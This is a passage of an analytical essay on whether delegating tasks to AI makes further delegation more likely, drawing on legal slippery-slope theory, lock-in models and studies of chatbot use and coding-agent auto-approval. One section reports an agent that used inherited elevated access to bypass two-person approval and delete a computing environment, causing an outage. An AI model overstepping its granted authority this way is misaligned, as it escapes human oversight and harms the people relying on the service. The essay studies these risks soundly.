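# How one delegation to AI makes the next more likely: slippery-slope mechanisms and the case for a ratchet

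## What a slippery slope is, and what would make it a ratchet

On a slippery slope, one decision makes a later, less welcome decision more likely. Lawyers and philosophers have argued about such slopes for decades, mostly over euthanasia, gun control and free speech. The same concern arises when people delegate to artificial intelligence (AI), which means giving an AI system a task, recommendation or decision that a person would otherwise have handled.

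A public office that pays benefits might start by letting an AI system draft letters to claimants, which an officer reads and signs. Then the system sorts incoming claims into simple and difficult ones. Later it recommends a decision on each claim, and an officer accepts or changes the recommendation. Finally, it decides the claims itself, and a claimant who disagrees can appeal to a human. Many people who would welcome the drafted letters would oppose letting the system decide claims. Whether that gives them a reason to object to the letters depends on whether the letters make the later steps more likely.

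The direct contribution of a delegation is the effect it would have if it changed no later choice. For the letters, this is small, with some hours saved and perhaps some clumsy sentences. The indirect effect is the effect a delegation has by changing the probability of later delegations. The difference matters because people might lose influence over their institutions through many acts that are each harmless, an outcome Jan Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment. The direct contribution of any one act would then be no reason to refuse it, so the case for refusing may have to rest on its indirect effect.

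### Where other people will draw the line

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh defines a slippery slope broadly, as any case in which a decision A that you might like has the effect of "materially increasing the probability that others will bring about decision B", where you oppose B. B need not be a more extreme version of A, and A can lead to B logically or psychologically, gradually or suddenly. Volokh uses this broad definition because someone deciding whether to support A wants to know if it will lead others to B by any route.

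Volokh's main example is the fear that gun registration will lead to confiscation, and he finds six ways it could. Registration might make gun ownership look like a privilege that the state grants. Voters might ignore it as too small to matter, then ignore each later step for the same reason. A win might give gun-control campaigners momentum. Tiresome paperwork might reduce the number of gun owners, and so their voting power. The police could use the register to find which houses to search, which would make confiscation easier, and the register might also provide legal grounds for a search. Volokh finds only the last two fairly plausible, and neither requires anyone to change their mind about guns, so a definition of slippery slopes based on changing attitudes would exclude both.

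He also points out that A can make B less likely. Registration might rouse gun owners' groups, or work so badly that its supporters lose interest. In the benefits office, a batch of wrong letters could put the staff off automation for years.

The usual reply to a slippery slope argument is that a sensible line exists between A and B, so we can do A now and refuse B later. Whitman and Rizzo, in *Paternalist Slopes* (2007), answer that the person who decides later may be someone else. They borrow the philosopher Bernard Williams's contrast between a reasonable distinction, for which there is a sensible argument, and an effective distinction, which people can defend as a matter of social or psychological fact. The manager who brings in the letter-drafting tool may firmly believe that no machine should decide a claim. Her successor gets the software, a backlog and a smaller budget, and may not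 share her view. The successor doesn't need majority support either, because, as Volokh notes about voters, a minority can be enough to produce a slippery slope if it holds the swing vote.

### The logical claim and the causal claim

People also use "slippery slope" for a claim about consistency. *Slippery Slope Arguments*, a survey written for *Philosophy Compass*, separates the logical claim that accepting A commits one to accepting B from the empirical prediction that B will follow. One of its examples of the logical kind is Keown's argument against euthanasia. He argues that voluntary euthanasia already requires a doctor to judge that the patient would be better off dead, and that if this judgement is enough to justify killing, it also justifies killing patients who cannot consent.

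In the benefits office, the counterpart would be that officers accept nearly every recommendation, so recommending and deciding do not differ in any way that matters, and anyone who permits one must permit the other. This argument concerns what people ought to accept, so whether it is sound does not determine whether the office will take the next step. Predicting that requires separate evidence.

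A second logical version moves from A to B through a chain of tiny differences, like the ancient puzzle of the heap that loses one grain of sand at a time. The survey reports wide agreement that this version is invalid. The exact speed limit is arbitrary, since 28 or 32 miles an hour might save as many lives as 30, but fast driving is still more dangerous than slow driving. An invalid argument can still lead to B if later officials find the similarity between neighbouring steps persuasive, because they may then take the next step.

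Walton (2015) recounts in *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument* that logic textbooks have listed the slippery slope among the informal fallacies since the 1960s, though some concede that it can be a good argument. Many slippery slope arguments are bad because the speaker asserts a slide without explaining how it would happen. In *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* (2003), Rizzo and Whitman require three parts: an acceptable first decision, an unacceptable later one, and a process by which the first makes the second more likely. "Letters today, automatic refusals tomorrow" lacks the process. An argument with all three parts may still be weak. Van der Burg (2012), in an encyclopedia article titled *Slippery Slope Arguments*, holds that such arguments are not fallacies but are seldom fully convincing, and that they matter most in institutions such as law, where they can shift the burden of proof.

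Walton objects that Volokh's definition does not distinguish slippery slopes from ordinary warnings about bad consequences. He argues that a slope must pass through a grey zone, usually created by a vague term, where the person taking the steps loses the ability to stop.

 

The wording of Volokh's definition already answers part of the objection. A standard example contrasts two warnings about legalizing cannabis: that it would cause lung disease, and that it would soften attitudes and lead to legal heroin. Volokh's definition excludes the first because lung disease is not a decision. Unlike Walton's, his definition includes slides that involve no vagueness, such as the gun register. That breadth is useful for AI, since an office that can state exactly how sorting differs from deciding may still slide from one to the other if deciding has become easy.

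### When slopes are unlikely

Volokh concedes to sceptics that slopes would be unlikely if voters and legislators were fully rational, had unlimited time for politics and had single-peaked preferences, because a B that was unpopular before A would stay unpopular after it. A person has single-peaked preferences if she has one favourite point on a scale and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. Suppose 30% of voters want no street cameras, 40% want plain cameras and 30% want cameras with face recognition. The middle group can vote with the supporters of face recognition to get cameras, then with the opponents of cameras to block face recognition.

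This changes if some people like the middle option least. In another of his examples, marijuana is legal (0), and voters can ban it and enforce the ban lightly (A) or strictly (B). Some voters would rather keep it legal but think a lightly enforced ban is worse than a strictly enforced one. A change needs 55% of the vote.

| Order of preference | Share of voters | 0 to B | 0 to A | A to B | B to 0 |
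|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, A, B | 10% | no | no | no | yes |
| 0, B, A | 20% | no | no | yes | yes |
| A, 0, B | 20% | no | yes | no | yes |
| A, B, 0 | 10% | yes | yes | no | no |
| B, 0, A | 10% | yes | no | yes | no |
| B, A, 0 | 30% | yes | yes | yes | no |
| In favour | | 50% | 60% | 60% | 50% |

A strict ban fails if proposed outright, but it passes in two steps and then survives an attempt at repeal, even though nobody's preferences have changed. The voters in the third row, who wanted only a mild ban, helped bring about the result they like least. A benefits officer could have the same pattern of preferences. She would rather assess claims herself, but she would let a machine decide them before she would spend her days checking its recommendations.

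Other slopes depend on other departures from the ideal conditions. People short of time ignore small changes, and people who rely on rules of thumb may take a law's existence as a sign that it is right. In the case of the gun owners' shrinking vote, the people who decide on B are no longer quite the people who decided on A, a departure that the list of conditions omits. We can check any proposed mechanism for AI delegation the same way, by asking which condition fails in the office at hand.

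### Why a rising series proves little

A little notation makes the indirect effect precise. Let *d* be the direct harm of A, *H* the harm of B, *p*₁ the probability of B if A goes ahead, and *p*₀ the probability of B if it does not. The expected harm that A adds is then

*d* + (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *H*.

The second term is the indirect effect. (If B in turn makes further delegations more likely, the effects compound. The multiplier is the total number of delegations that result from one act, including the act itself.) Suppose an office that automates its letters has a 60% chance of automating its decisions within ten years, and an otherwise identical office that doesn't automate its letters has a 58% chance. Automating the letters then raises the chance by only two percentage points, even though the chance is high.

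An observer who watches the office take all four steps sees their order but not whether one caused the next. Over the same years the models improved and prices fell, and either change could have made each step attractive without the earlier ones. A factor that leads to both the earlier and the later delegation, without either causing the other, is a common cause. It raises *p*₁ and *p*₀ together and can leave their difference at zero. Volokh describes a likely case from American history. Opponents of the Constitution feared that a small federal government would grow into a large one, and it did, but he thinks changes in technology, commerce and world politics probably made a strong federal government inevitable. He left out full case studies because it is generally very hard to tell whether one legal change caused another.

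People make the opposite mistake just as easily. Once B has happened, they tend to assume that powerful forces made it certain, and they overlook path dependence, in which the long-run outcome depends on early events as well as present conditions. Better evidence would come from offices that adopted the letter tool for reasons unrelated to their interest in AI, for example because it came free with a new records system. If those offices automate decisions no sooner than similar offices without the tool, the tool probably did not cause the later automation.

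### Three tests for a ratchet

Delegation to AI is a slippery slope if the first delegation causes the next. It is also a ratchet if the resulting shift lasts and is harder to reverse than it was to make.

In the benefits office, the letters pass the causal test only if, without them, the office would have started sorting claims by machine later or not at all. They could pass, for example, because the letter project put the paper files into a form that the sorting system can read. They fail the test if every office in the country bought sorting software in the same spring because of a new model.

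To test whether the shift lasts, suppose the supplier doubles its price, or a new director prefers human caseworkers. If officers take the work back, the shift has not lasted. If the machine stays, that alone does not show that the office is trapped. Rizzo and Whitman record the objection that a later decision may look right when it is made, because values have changed. The office may also have kept the machine because it turned out to treat claimants more fairly. If people like the arrangement and could easily undo it, it is not a ratchet.

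The third test therefore compares the money, time, skill or political effort needed to return a task to people with what it took to delegate it. In *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, Dedyaev (2026) describes MiDAS, Michigan's system for detecting fraud in unemployment benefits, which falsely accused tens of thousands of people. Switching it on took one administrative decision, but reversing it took nine years and a $20 million settlement. He attributes this difference partly to the fact that officials can count money saved and violations found in a budget report, but not crises that never happened. A caseworker could also soften a rule for one family, whereas softening a rule in software means redesigning the system.

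This is good evidence that reversal can be expensive, but the $20 million settlement compensates for past wrongs and does not measure the cost of putting people back on the work. Dedyaev's "institutional ratchet" is also a drift within one system, from helping claimants to policing them, which leaves open whether one delegation causes another. He does not treat the drift as built into the technology, since he contrasts Michigan with a homelessness-prevention system in Los Angeles County that places the burden of errors on the state.

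The four steps in the benefits office probably differ on this test. Officers who still handle claims every day could go back to writing their own letters within a week. Taking back the decisions would mean hiring and training assessors while new claims kept arriving. The right of appeal helps somewhat, because it keeps a few officers who can still decide claims, but they could not take over the whole caseload.

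## Lowered costs and pressure from competitors

Volokh's *Cost-Lowering Slippery Slopes*, posted on The Volokh Conspiracy, describes slopes in which decision A lowers the cost of making decision B work. In his example, gun registration makes confiscation easier because the police can use the register to find the guns. Without a register, the government can search every home, which costs a lot and angers people who own no guns. It can also rely on informers, which may be unpopular, or accept that many owners will keep their guns, in which case the law may not be worth having. With a register, the police need to search only the homes of registered owners who fail to hand over their weapons, and people who thought confiscation too expensive can then support it.

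Gun confiscation followed gun registration in England, New York City and Australia. Volokh thinks it likely that the registers helped, but he admits nobody can be sure. For example, public alarm about shootings could have produced both the registration and the confiscation.

### How a cheaper step wins more votes

Suppose that 100 people vote on whether software should decide every claim at a benefits office. Forty want this whatever it costs, 25 would accept it only if it were cheap, and 35 would never accept it. The office's files are all on paper, so automation would mean paying to digitise them first, and the proposal fails by 40 votes to 60. If the files were already digital, the 25 would vote yes and it would pass by 65 to 35.

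Now suppose the office proposes to digitise the files and leave the decisions to its officers. The 40 vote for this, and the 25 vote against it as a waste of money. Of the 35 who reject automation, 15 vote for digitisation because officers would find files faster. Digitisation passes by 55 to 45, and automation then passes by 65 to 35. Without the votes of the 15, the files would have stayed on paper, so they helped to bring about the outcome they most opposed.

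The 25 have multi-peaked preferences because they like the middle option least. They would rather spend nothing, but once the money is spent, they prefer automatic decisions to digital files that officers still work through by hand. Volokh's *Cost-Lowering Slippery Slopes as Multi-Peaked Preferences Slippery Slopes*, published in The Volokh Conspiracy, shows that every cost-lowering slope has this structure. In its example of street cameras, only 42% of voters would pay for cameras with face recognition if someone proposed both at once, but 56% vote for plain cameras, and 60% later vote to add face recognition.

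Voters who see this coming may reject A for fear of B, so A can fail even when a majority favours it on its own. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Being Alert to the Slippery Slope Risk* calls this "the slippery slope inefficiency". In the invented vote, the 15 would have to give up faster files to be safe from automation.

A may also make B more likely by reducing ignorance about how to do B. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Cost-Lowering Slippery Slopes, the Costs of Uncertainty, and Learning Curves* gives the example of a small programme that pays for some children to attend private schools (A). By running it, a government learns which schools to admit and how to supervise them, and voters who doubted the government's competence may come to support a programme for all children (B). If the small programme fails, those voters will probably doubt the government's competence more, and B becomes less likely.

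With a different pattern of preferences, failure makes B more likely. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Enforcement Need Slippery Slopes*, Volokh uses the earlier vote on marijuana as an example, because some people who did not want a ban still want it enforced once it exists. He also cites William Howard Taft, who opposed Prohibition because he thought it unenforceable and then defended warrantless wiretaps to enforce it. The same could happen in a benefits office that told its officers to follow the software's recommendations, if half of them ignored the instruction. A manager who never much wanted the software might think a widely ignored rule is the worst arrangement, and let the software make the decisions instead.

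### What an office pays for only once

Volokh suggests asking what information, tools, experience and legal power a measure would give the government, and which further measures those would make cheaper. The same questions apply to an office that has bought software to draft letters and is considering buying software to sort claims.

| Expense | What the second system can reuse | What the office may have to pay again |
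|---|---|---|
| Data access | Digital files and agreements to share data | Data that only the new task needs, such as medical evidence |
| Integration | The connection to the case records | A connection that lets the software change those records |
| Procurement | A contract that covers the supplier's other products | A new tender, if the contract is narrow |
| Security review | The checks on the supplier | Checks on the new use |
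| Permissions | Accounts and access rights | New rights, if the old ones are too narrow |
| Staff knowledge | Experience of running such software | Training for the new task |

How much of the total falls in the middle column will vary, and one large expense belongs mostly in the right column. Economists call it co-invention, the work of turning a general technology into something useful in a particular organisation. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, argues that a firm may hold many AI applications at once and that each should count separately, because they differ in novelty, source and purpose. One example is the accounting firm KPMG, which bought an AI assistant that any competitor could buy and gave it the firm's records of past software migrations. The hard part was judging which of three million documents were worth including. That selection would be of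 little use to an assistant for tax advice, so KPMG would have to repeat much of the work to build one.

Access rights are probably the easiest item to reuse, because reusing them may not require a decision. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 reported incidents into twelve kinds of failure between people and AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions towards a user's goal. One kind, overextension of delegated authority, covers 44 incidents in which permissions or decisions that users delegated for one purpose gradually extended into broader activities. A person took part in each step of the work in 16 of these incidents, and the agent took the lead in the other 28.

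In one of the 28 cases, from December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was assigned to fix a bug and inherited an engineer's elevated access. This let it bypass the two-person approval that such changes normally required. It deleted and rebuilt a computing environment, which took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. In a case where the AI had less autonomy, Microsoft's Copilot kept returning material from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had deleted them or made them private.

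In these cases, old permissions covered new uses with no extra effort. They are weaker evidence for a slippery slope, because that requires people to decide to delegate more, and here the agent's reach grew without any such decision. The counts also depend on which failures became public, so Wang and colleagues do not use them to measure how common the problem is. People can also take permissions back. Amazon, for example, tightened its review requirements after the outage.

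### Whether firms expand from a first use

If a first AI system makes the next one cheaper, firms that already use AI should keep finding more for it to do. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) counts the tokens, or word fragments, produced by ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of OpenAI's chatbot that organisations buy for their staff. The total rose about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among firms that had adopted the product by June 2025, it rose nearly fourfold, so these firms accounted for about half of the overall increase.

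Lowered costs would produce this pattern, but so would better models, which reached both old and new customers. Longer answers would raise the count even if nobody delegated a new task. The data cover one product, and every author was an OpenAI employee or paid contractor.

A broader survey suggests slower expansion. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux et al., 2026) reports, using US Census Bureau data, that about 18% of firms were using AI in April 2026. Of those, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, such as marketing or IT. Among firms that had used AI to replace tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number. Most firms evidently do not extend AI quickly to the rest of their work after first using it. However, some may have adopted it too recently to expand, and only about 10% of the businesses sampled responded.

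Neither source compares firms that bought a first system for unrelated reasons with similar firms that did not buy one, so neither isolates the effect of the first purchase.

### When the payoff depends on other people's choices

An organisation's costs and benefits also depend on what others choose. The economist W. Brian Arthur imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Each side becomes more attractive as more drivers use it, so once one side is far enough ahead, perhaps by chance, everyone joins it. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, writes the payoff from adopting a technology in the form

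a + r n,

where a is what the technology is worth to a user if nobody else has it, n is the number of people who have already adopted it, and r is what each of them adds to its value. If r is positive, there are increasing returns. A user who would get 2 more from one technology than from its rival when both are new will still choose the rival once its lead in users, multiplied by r, exceeds 2. With r at 0.05, that takes a lead of more than 40 users.

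In the basic model in Arthur (1989), *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, one technology eventually takes the whole market. Early chance events can determine which one, and it may not be the one that would have served people best. A small subsidy for the loser then has no effect, because the gap in payoffs keeps widening. Arthur adds that expectations can strengthen this tendency. A firm might adopt an AI system partly because it expects its competitors to do so.

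Some technologies have decreasing returns. Hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as it spreads, because builders use the best dam sites first. For AI, returns could increase if more users meant better products and more trained staff, or decrease if demand pushed up the price of computing power.

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, adapts the formula to people who hand work to an AI system and check little of what comes back:

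U_A(n_A) = P_A(n_A) / C_A + r n_A.

Here A is the practice of delegating in this way, n_A is the number of people who follow it, and U_A is its value to each of them. P_A is the quality of the result and C_A is the effort it takes. Quality per unit of effort replaces Arthur's fixed value a. As before, r is the gain from each person who works the same way. Hila assumes that quality falls as n_A grows, at least once n_A passes some level, because undetected errors spread and people become worse at spotting them.

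To see what the formula implies, suppose 100 firms compete to prepare tax returns. A careful firm achieves a quality of 90 with 10 hours of work, or 9 per hour. A firm that delegates needs only 5 hours. Its quality starts at 80 with a good AI tool or 65 with a weaker one, and falls by 0.4 for every firm that delegates. Every firm also gains 0.05 for each firm that works as it does, perhaps because software and training courses cater for the more common method. (Hila's formula covers only delegation, so the careful firms follow Arthur's.) The payoffs are roughly as follows.

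| Firms that delegate | Careful firm | Firm delegating to the good tool | Firm delegating to the weaker tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 14 | 16 | 13 |
| Half | 11.5 | 14.5 | 11.5 |
| Almost all | 9 | 13 | 10 |

With the good tool, a firm does better by delegating, no matter how many others do. So they all delegate, and each ends up with 13, although each would have had 14 if all had stayed careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Hila describes it for two users who can either check the AI's work when the task requires it or delegate as much as possible. A user does best by delegating while the other checks (T), less well if both check (R), worse if both delegate (P), and worst as the only one who checks (S). The order T > R > P > S defines the dilemma, and the four payoffs in the table are 16, 14, 13 and 9.

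However, a prisoner's dilemma is not yet a slippery slope, because the first firm's choice to delegate does not cause the second's. With the good tool, every firm would delegate even if no other firm did, so the tool's quality causes both choices.

With the weaker tool, no firm gains by delegating first. But suppose the supplier offers a discount until 60 firms have signed up, and then withdraws it. Delegating now yields about 11.2 and careful work 11, so the 60 firms keep delegating and the other 40 join them, until every firm gets 10 instead of the original 14. Here the earlier delegations cause the later ones, and the shift outlasts the discount. Competitors' choices therefore create a slippery slope when a tool is not worth adopting alone but becomes worth adopting once enough rivals have it.

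The numbers in this example are invented, and Hila's model contains no data either. The order of the payoffs and the fall in quality are assumptions, and a different value of r can change the result. If r were zero, firms would stop switching to the good tool when about 88 of them used it, because careful work would pay just as well at that point. The result also changes if customers can recognise careful work and will pay more for it. Hila allows for other outcomes, including a lasting minority of users who check, and institutional rules that make checking worthwhile. Even full delegation may be only temporarily stable, because undetected errors could accumulate until people abandon it.

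### Whether a cheaper step is a better one

Someone could object that nothing went wrong when automation passed by 65 votes to 35, because automation was a bad choice while the files were on paper and is a good one now. An essay on path dependence at FindLaw, a legal reference site, makes the similar point that economists worry about lock-in only when it leads to something bad or excludes something better.

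The objection is right that a slippery slope driven by falling costs can lead to a good outcome. But the office counts only its own costs. If the software wrongly refuses claims, the claimants bear the losses from many of its mistakes, so automation can become cheaper for the office without becoming better overall. The 35 objected for reasons other than cost, and digitising the files doesn't address those reasons.

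An option may also be cheaper today only because people chose it earlier. Arthur suggests that steam cars might have turned out better than petrol cars if engineers had developed them as far. Petrol cars gained a small lead in America in the late 1890s, and manufacturers then improved the engines they were already building. Similarly, an office that spends its whole improvement budget on automation will not find out how well its officers could have worked with better tools.

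A second objection is that making automation cheaper does not make it expensive to reverse. The office can switch off the software and let its officers decide claims from the digital files, which are easier to use than paper. Yet a proposal to do so would get only 35 votes. The 25 had opposed automation because of the cost of digitising, and going back would not recover that money. Volokh gives the same reason for his voters keeping the cameras. So the shift can last even where reversal is cheap, as long as the costs that held people back were one-off. But if the supplier doubled its annual fee, the 25 might change sides, and automation would lose by 60 votes to 40.

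Reversal is expensive only if something else has changed, such as officers losing the skill to assess claims. Competition can also make reversal harder. Once all 100 tax firms use the weaker tool, a firm that returns to careful work on its own sees its payoff fall from 10 to 9. Together the firms could get back to 14, but more than half would have to switch before careful work paid better again. That would take about as large a push as the one that led them to adopt the tool. The supplier had a reason to pay for the first push because it was selling the tool. A professional body or a regulator could require the second, but no seller would profit from it in the same way.

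## Shifted attitudes: when an existing delegation comes to look right

Falling costs can lead an office from A to B without anyone changing their mind about automation. On an attitude-altering slope, A changes what people think of B. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, Volokh cites the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who wanted a total ban on guns. He thought a ban on assault weapons would do little to reduce crime, but valued it because it would get the public used to gun regulation. Volokh asks how this could work, since people could accept each step until they reach the level of regulation they always wanted, then stop. Three of his answers apply to the benefits office.

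### Taking what exists as a sign of what is right

People who lack the time to study a question may treat the fact that something is allowed as evidence that it is sound. Volokh calls this the is-ought heuristic. In 1979 the US Supreme Court ruled that the police don't need a warrant to record the numbers a person dials. When Congress considered similar tracking of internet use in 2001, most people on both sides assumed that the telephone rule was right and argued only about whether internet tracking resembled it.

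The inference can be a fallacy, but it can also be reasonable. Someone who knows nothing about the drug peyote may reasonably infer from Congress's ban that it is dangerous, since Congress presumably consulted experts. Similarly, a new manager at the benefits office who finds software already sorting the claims may assume that somebody tested it and that the lawyers approved it. If they did, the software's presence is some evidence that the delegation is sound. It is very little evidence if her predecessor switched the software on because it came free with the records system, but she may not know that this is what happened.

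Volokh conjectures that this kind of slope is more likely when people have no strong views on the subject, find it complicated, weigh each case pragmatically and trust the institution that made the earlier decision. Most officers probably have no strong views on sorting software and find it complicated. Trust would be missing in an office with a recent scandal, such as Michigan's false accusations of fraud, because staff would no longer take a system's existence as a sign that it works.

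How far the slope goes also depends on why people think A was adopted. In a companion post on The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh considers cameras that photograph drivers who run red lights. One justification is that the government may photograph people who are breaking traffic laws. A broader one is that it may record anything people do in public, which would also justify cameras on every street. The cameras outlast the debate about them, so people may later assume that the broader reason was the justification.

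The office might adopt its letter software because an officer reads every letter before it goes out. A few years later, staff may remember only a broader reason, that software does the clerical work as well as they do, which also supports letting it sort claims. Writing down the narrow reason would help, but Volokh doubts it would always be enough. He notes that people regularly cite one Supreme Court decision for a point that the Court explicitly refused to decide.

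### The option in the middle

A may also make B look moderate. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Attitude-Altering Slippery Slope and Extremeness Aversion Behavioral Effects, Plus …* describes an experiment in which people were asked which of two cameras was the better deal, and half chose the mid-level model over the cheap one. When other participants could also choose an expensive model, they favored the mid-level camera over the cheap one by more than two and a half to one.

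Before the benefits office sorts claims by machine, its main options might be to sort by hand, to let software sort, or to let software recommend decisions. The last is the most extreme. Once software sorts the claims, hand sorting may drop out of the discussion and fully automatic decisions may enter it. Letting software recommend decisions would then be the compromise, even though nobody had learned anything new about how well it does this.

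However, the camera experiment changed only the list of options. A supplier could also change the options by advertising a fully automatic version to an office that still sorts by hand. If the change in options is what makes recommendations look moderate, the earlier delegation did not cause the shift.

### Credit for somebody else's success

People may also support B because they wrongly think that A worked. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Erroneous Evaluation Slippery Slope* gives the example of a new gun law followed by a fall in crime. The law may have caused the fall, but so might a change in the age of the population or better policing. Suppose the benefits office's backlog shrank from 5,000 claims to 4,000 in the year after it bought sorting software. If unemployment also fell that year, fewer people applied, and the backlog might have shrunk without the software.

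People are more likely to overrate A when its benefits are easier to see than its costs. Faster processing shows up in the weekly figures, but a claimant whom the software wrongly puts in the slow queue may never find out why she waited. The manager who evaluates the software may also have chosen it, which would give her a reason to want it to have worked. When the costs are easier to see than the benefits, people underrate A instead.

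Volokh suggests that opponents of B should bargain for a sound evaluation while A is still under debate, because they have more power then than they will later. In the benefits office, they might ask for officers to sort a random half of the claims by hand for the first three months, so that the office could compare the two halves under the same economic conditions.

### Learning and drift

A change of mind is not always a mistake. People who oppose a market in human organs might see a limited one work well and decide they were wrong. Volokh observes that some would call this learning and others desensitization. He would still support A, despite the risk that it leads to B, if he doubted his own view of B and expected to be persuaded by whatever persuaded others.

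When people come to trust software to perform well, there is a more objective way to tell whether they are learning from evidence or their attitudes are drifting, which is to check whether their trust rose because the system has performed well.

Two officers might each handle 200 of the software's recommendations on claims. One assesses every claim herself and finds the software right 190 times. The other accepts all 200 without opening the files and hears no complaints. Both end up trusting the software more, but the second has far less reason to, because many claimants who receive a wrong decision never complain. Even the first officer has learned only how accurate the software is on claims like those 200, not whether a person ought to make the decision, which is partly a question of fairness and responsibility.

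### Two tasks with a chatbot, and the next two

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, tested whether using AI once makes people more likely to use it again. They ran three preregistered studies with a total of 2,691 US adults, who did small tasks online, such as adding 27 and 56 or finding another word for "enjoy". The harder versions, such as finding five other words, still took less than five minutes.

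In the first study, 498 people could consult a chatbot on each of four tasks. They used it on 47% of tasks, whereas a separate group had predicted 33%. On the easy versions, the figures were 38% and 20%.

The second study measured how much time and effort the chatbot saved. Yu and colleagues randomly assigned 1,001 people to work alone or with it, and asked 600 people to estimate the results. The estimates implied a saving of 55.7 seconds per task, but the actual saving was 7.5 seconds, too small to distinguish from zero. On easy tasks, the chatbot made people 10 seconds slower, largely because they had to write a prompt. It reduced reported mental effort by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, less than the 0.9 people had expected. So someone who cared more about effort than time had a reason to use it.

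The third study bears most directly on slippery slopes. It randomly assigned 592 people to five groups. Two groups had to use the chatbot for two tasks, which were easy for one group and harder for the other. Another two groups did the same kinds of task without it, and the fifth filled in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use the chatbot.

People who had done the chatbot tasks used the chatbot on 44.5% of later tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who had worked alone. The questionnaire group used it about as rarely as those who had worked alone, which suggests that using the chatbot raised later use, rather than that working alone lowered it.

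Because participants were assigned at random to start with or without the chatbot, neither better models nor differences in personality can explain the gap. On this small scale, the first delegation caused later ones. The effect is less likely to come from people learning how useful the chatbot was. In the second study, the chatbot saved time on several of the harder tasks, so people who began with harder tasks should have learned the most, but those who began with easy tasks were no less likely to use it afterwards.

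Participants who had started with the chatbot also judged speed less accurately. Most participants agreed that the final tasks were faster to do alone, but this group agreed less strongly. This resembles Volokh's erroneous evaluation, since they credited the chatbot with time it did not save. However, they answered after the final tasks, so some may have been justifying a choice they had just made.

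People who chose the chatbot for the final tasks took about 7 seconds longer than those who did not, but people who find a task difficult may be both slower and more likely to ask for help. The 10-second loss in the second study is stronger evidence that the chatbot slowed people down, because that study randomly assigned who used it.

Yu and colleagues observed the carry-over only on the next two tasks, so it lasted minutes at most in their data. They accept that it may have been inertia, and one participant explained that they were "already using the chatbot". Such an effect might disappear by the next morning. The participants also had little reason to care about their answers, unlike an officer whose decision affects a family's rent.

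The study does not test the is-ought heuristic either, because its participants judged a tool they had used themselves, while the new manager in the benefits office relies on a decision somebody else made.

### More delegation without more trust

If people were simply learning that a system is good, their trust should rise along with their willingness to delegate. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) measured both in 56 students at the Politecnico di Milano, most of whom studied computer science or engineering. Each student watched seven short videos and answered a question about the order of events in each. The students then saw an answer that supposedly came from an AI system, rated their trust in the system, and chose whether to reject the AI's help on a similar task in future, use it and check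 the result, or delegate fully.

With each successive video, the odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation rose by about 22% (odds ratio 1.22, 95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.45). If that rate held throughout, the odds would more than triple between the first video and the seventh. A student with a 10% chance of choosing full delegation at the start would have a 27% chance by the end.

Trust showed no matching rise over the session, but when a student's trust was one point above their own average on the five-point scale, the odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation were about 15 times higher. The gradual increase in delegation was in addition to this effect.

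The students became more willing to delegate without their trust growing, which looks like drift, but they may instead have become tired or come to understand the task better. The analysis was exploratory, and the interval only just excludes no effect. Of the 87 people who opened the study, 31 did not finish a full session, so the results describe only people patient enough to finish.

The students' choices also concerned an imaginary future task and did not affect the next video, so the study cannot show that one delegation causes another. At most, it shows that repeated contact with an AI system makes people more willing to delegate. Even then, the students chose full delegation in only 48 of 392 cases, and chose to use the AI and check its work in 230.

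### Who stays a user

Both experiments were short, but Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has data on people who used an AI system at work for months. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that the company published a study of millions of interactions in February 2026. Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software. Its users can approve each action in advance or turn on auto-approval, which lets the agent proceed without asking.

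New users fully auto-approved about 20% of their sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Blockchain News reports that the share passed 40% among users with about 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose over the same range of experience, from about 5% of turns to about 9%.

The interruptions suggest that experienced users had not simply stopped paying attention. Someone who approves each action can stop the agent by saying no, whereas someone who uses auto-approval has to interrupt it. At least part of the rise is therefore to be expected when people switch from approving actions to monitoring them. The rise does not show whether they catch as many mistakes.

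Experienced users may have turned to auto-approval because the agent had earned their trust, or because they had tired of clicking through permission prompts. Anthropic also suggests, in the text reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that some users may only have been adjusting the product to give the agent the independence they preferred, since manual approval is the default.

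Better models are a possible common cause. If they were the whole explanation, the time the agent worked on its own should have jumped whenever a new model came out, but Blockchain News reports that it rose smoothly across releases. This weakens the explanation without ruling it out, because the product also improved between releases. The Decoder mentions both these improvements and users setting more ambitious tasks.

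The most serious difficulty is that new and experienced users are different groups. Suppose 100 people try the agent. Twenty auto-approve everything from the first day, and the other 80 approve every action by hand. All 20 enjoy it and stay, while 50 of the 80 find it tedious and leave. If everyone runs the same number of sessions, auto-approval rises from 20% to 40% of sessions, although nobody has changed their behaviour.

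Users who reach 750 sessions are unusual. The auto-approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who got there by mid-February averaged about five sessions a day, including weekends. To distinguish a change in attitude from a change in which users remain, Anthropic would have to compare these users' later sessions with their own first ones.

A later Anthropic study does not settle the matter. It analysed about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, fewer than two each, which is too few to show much about how any one person changed. It also reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code, but that average leaves out people who tried it and gave up.

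### Habit or personality

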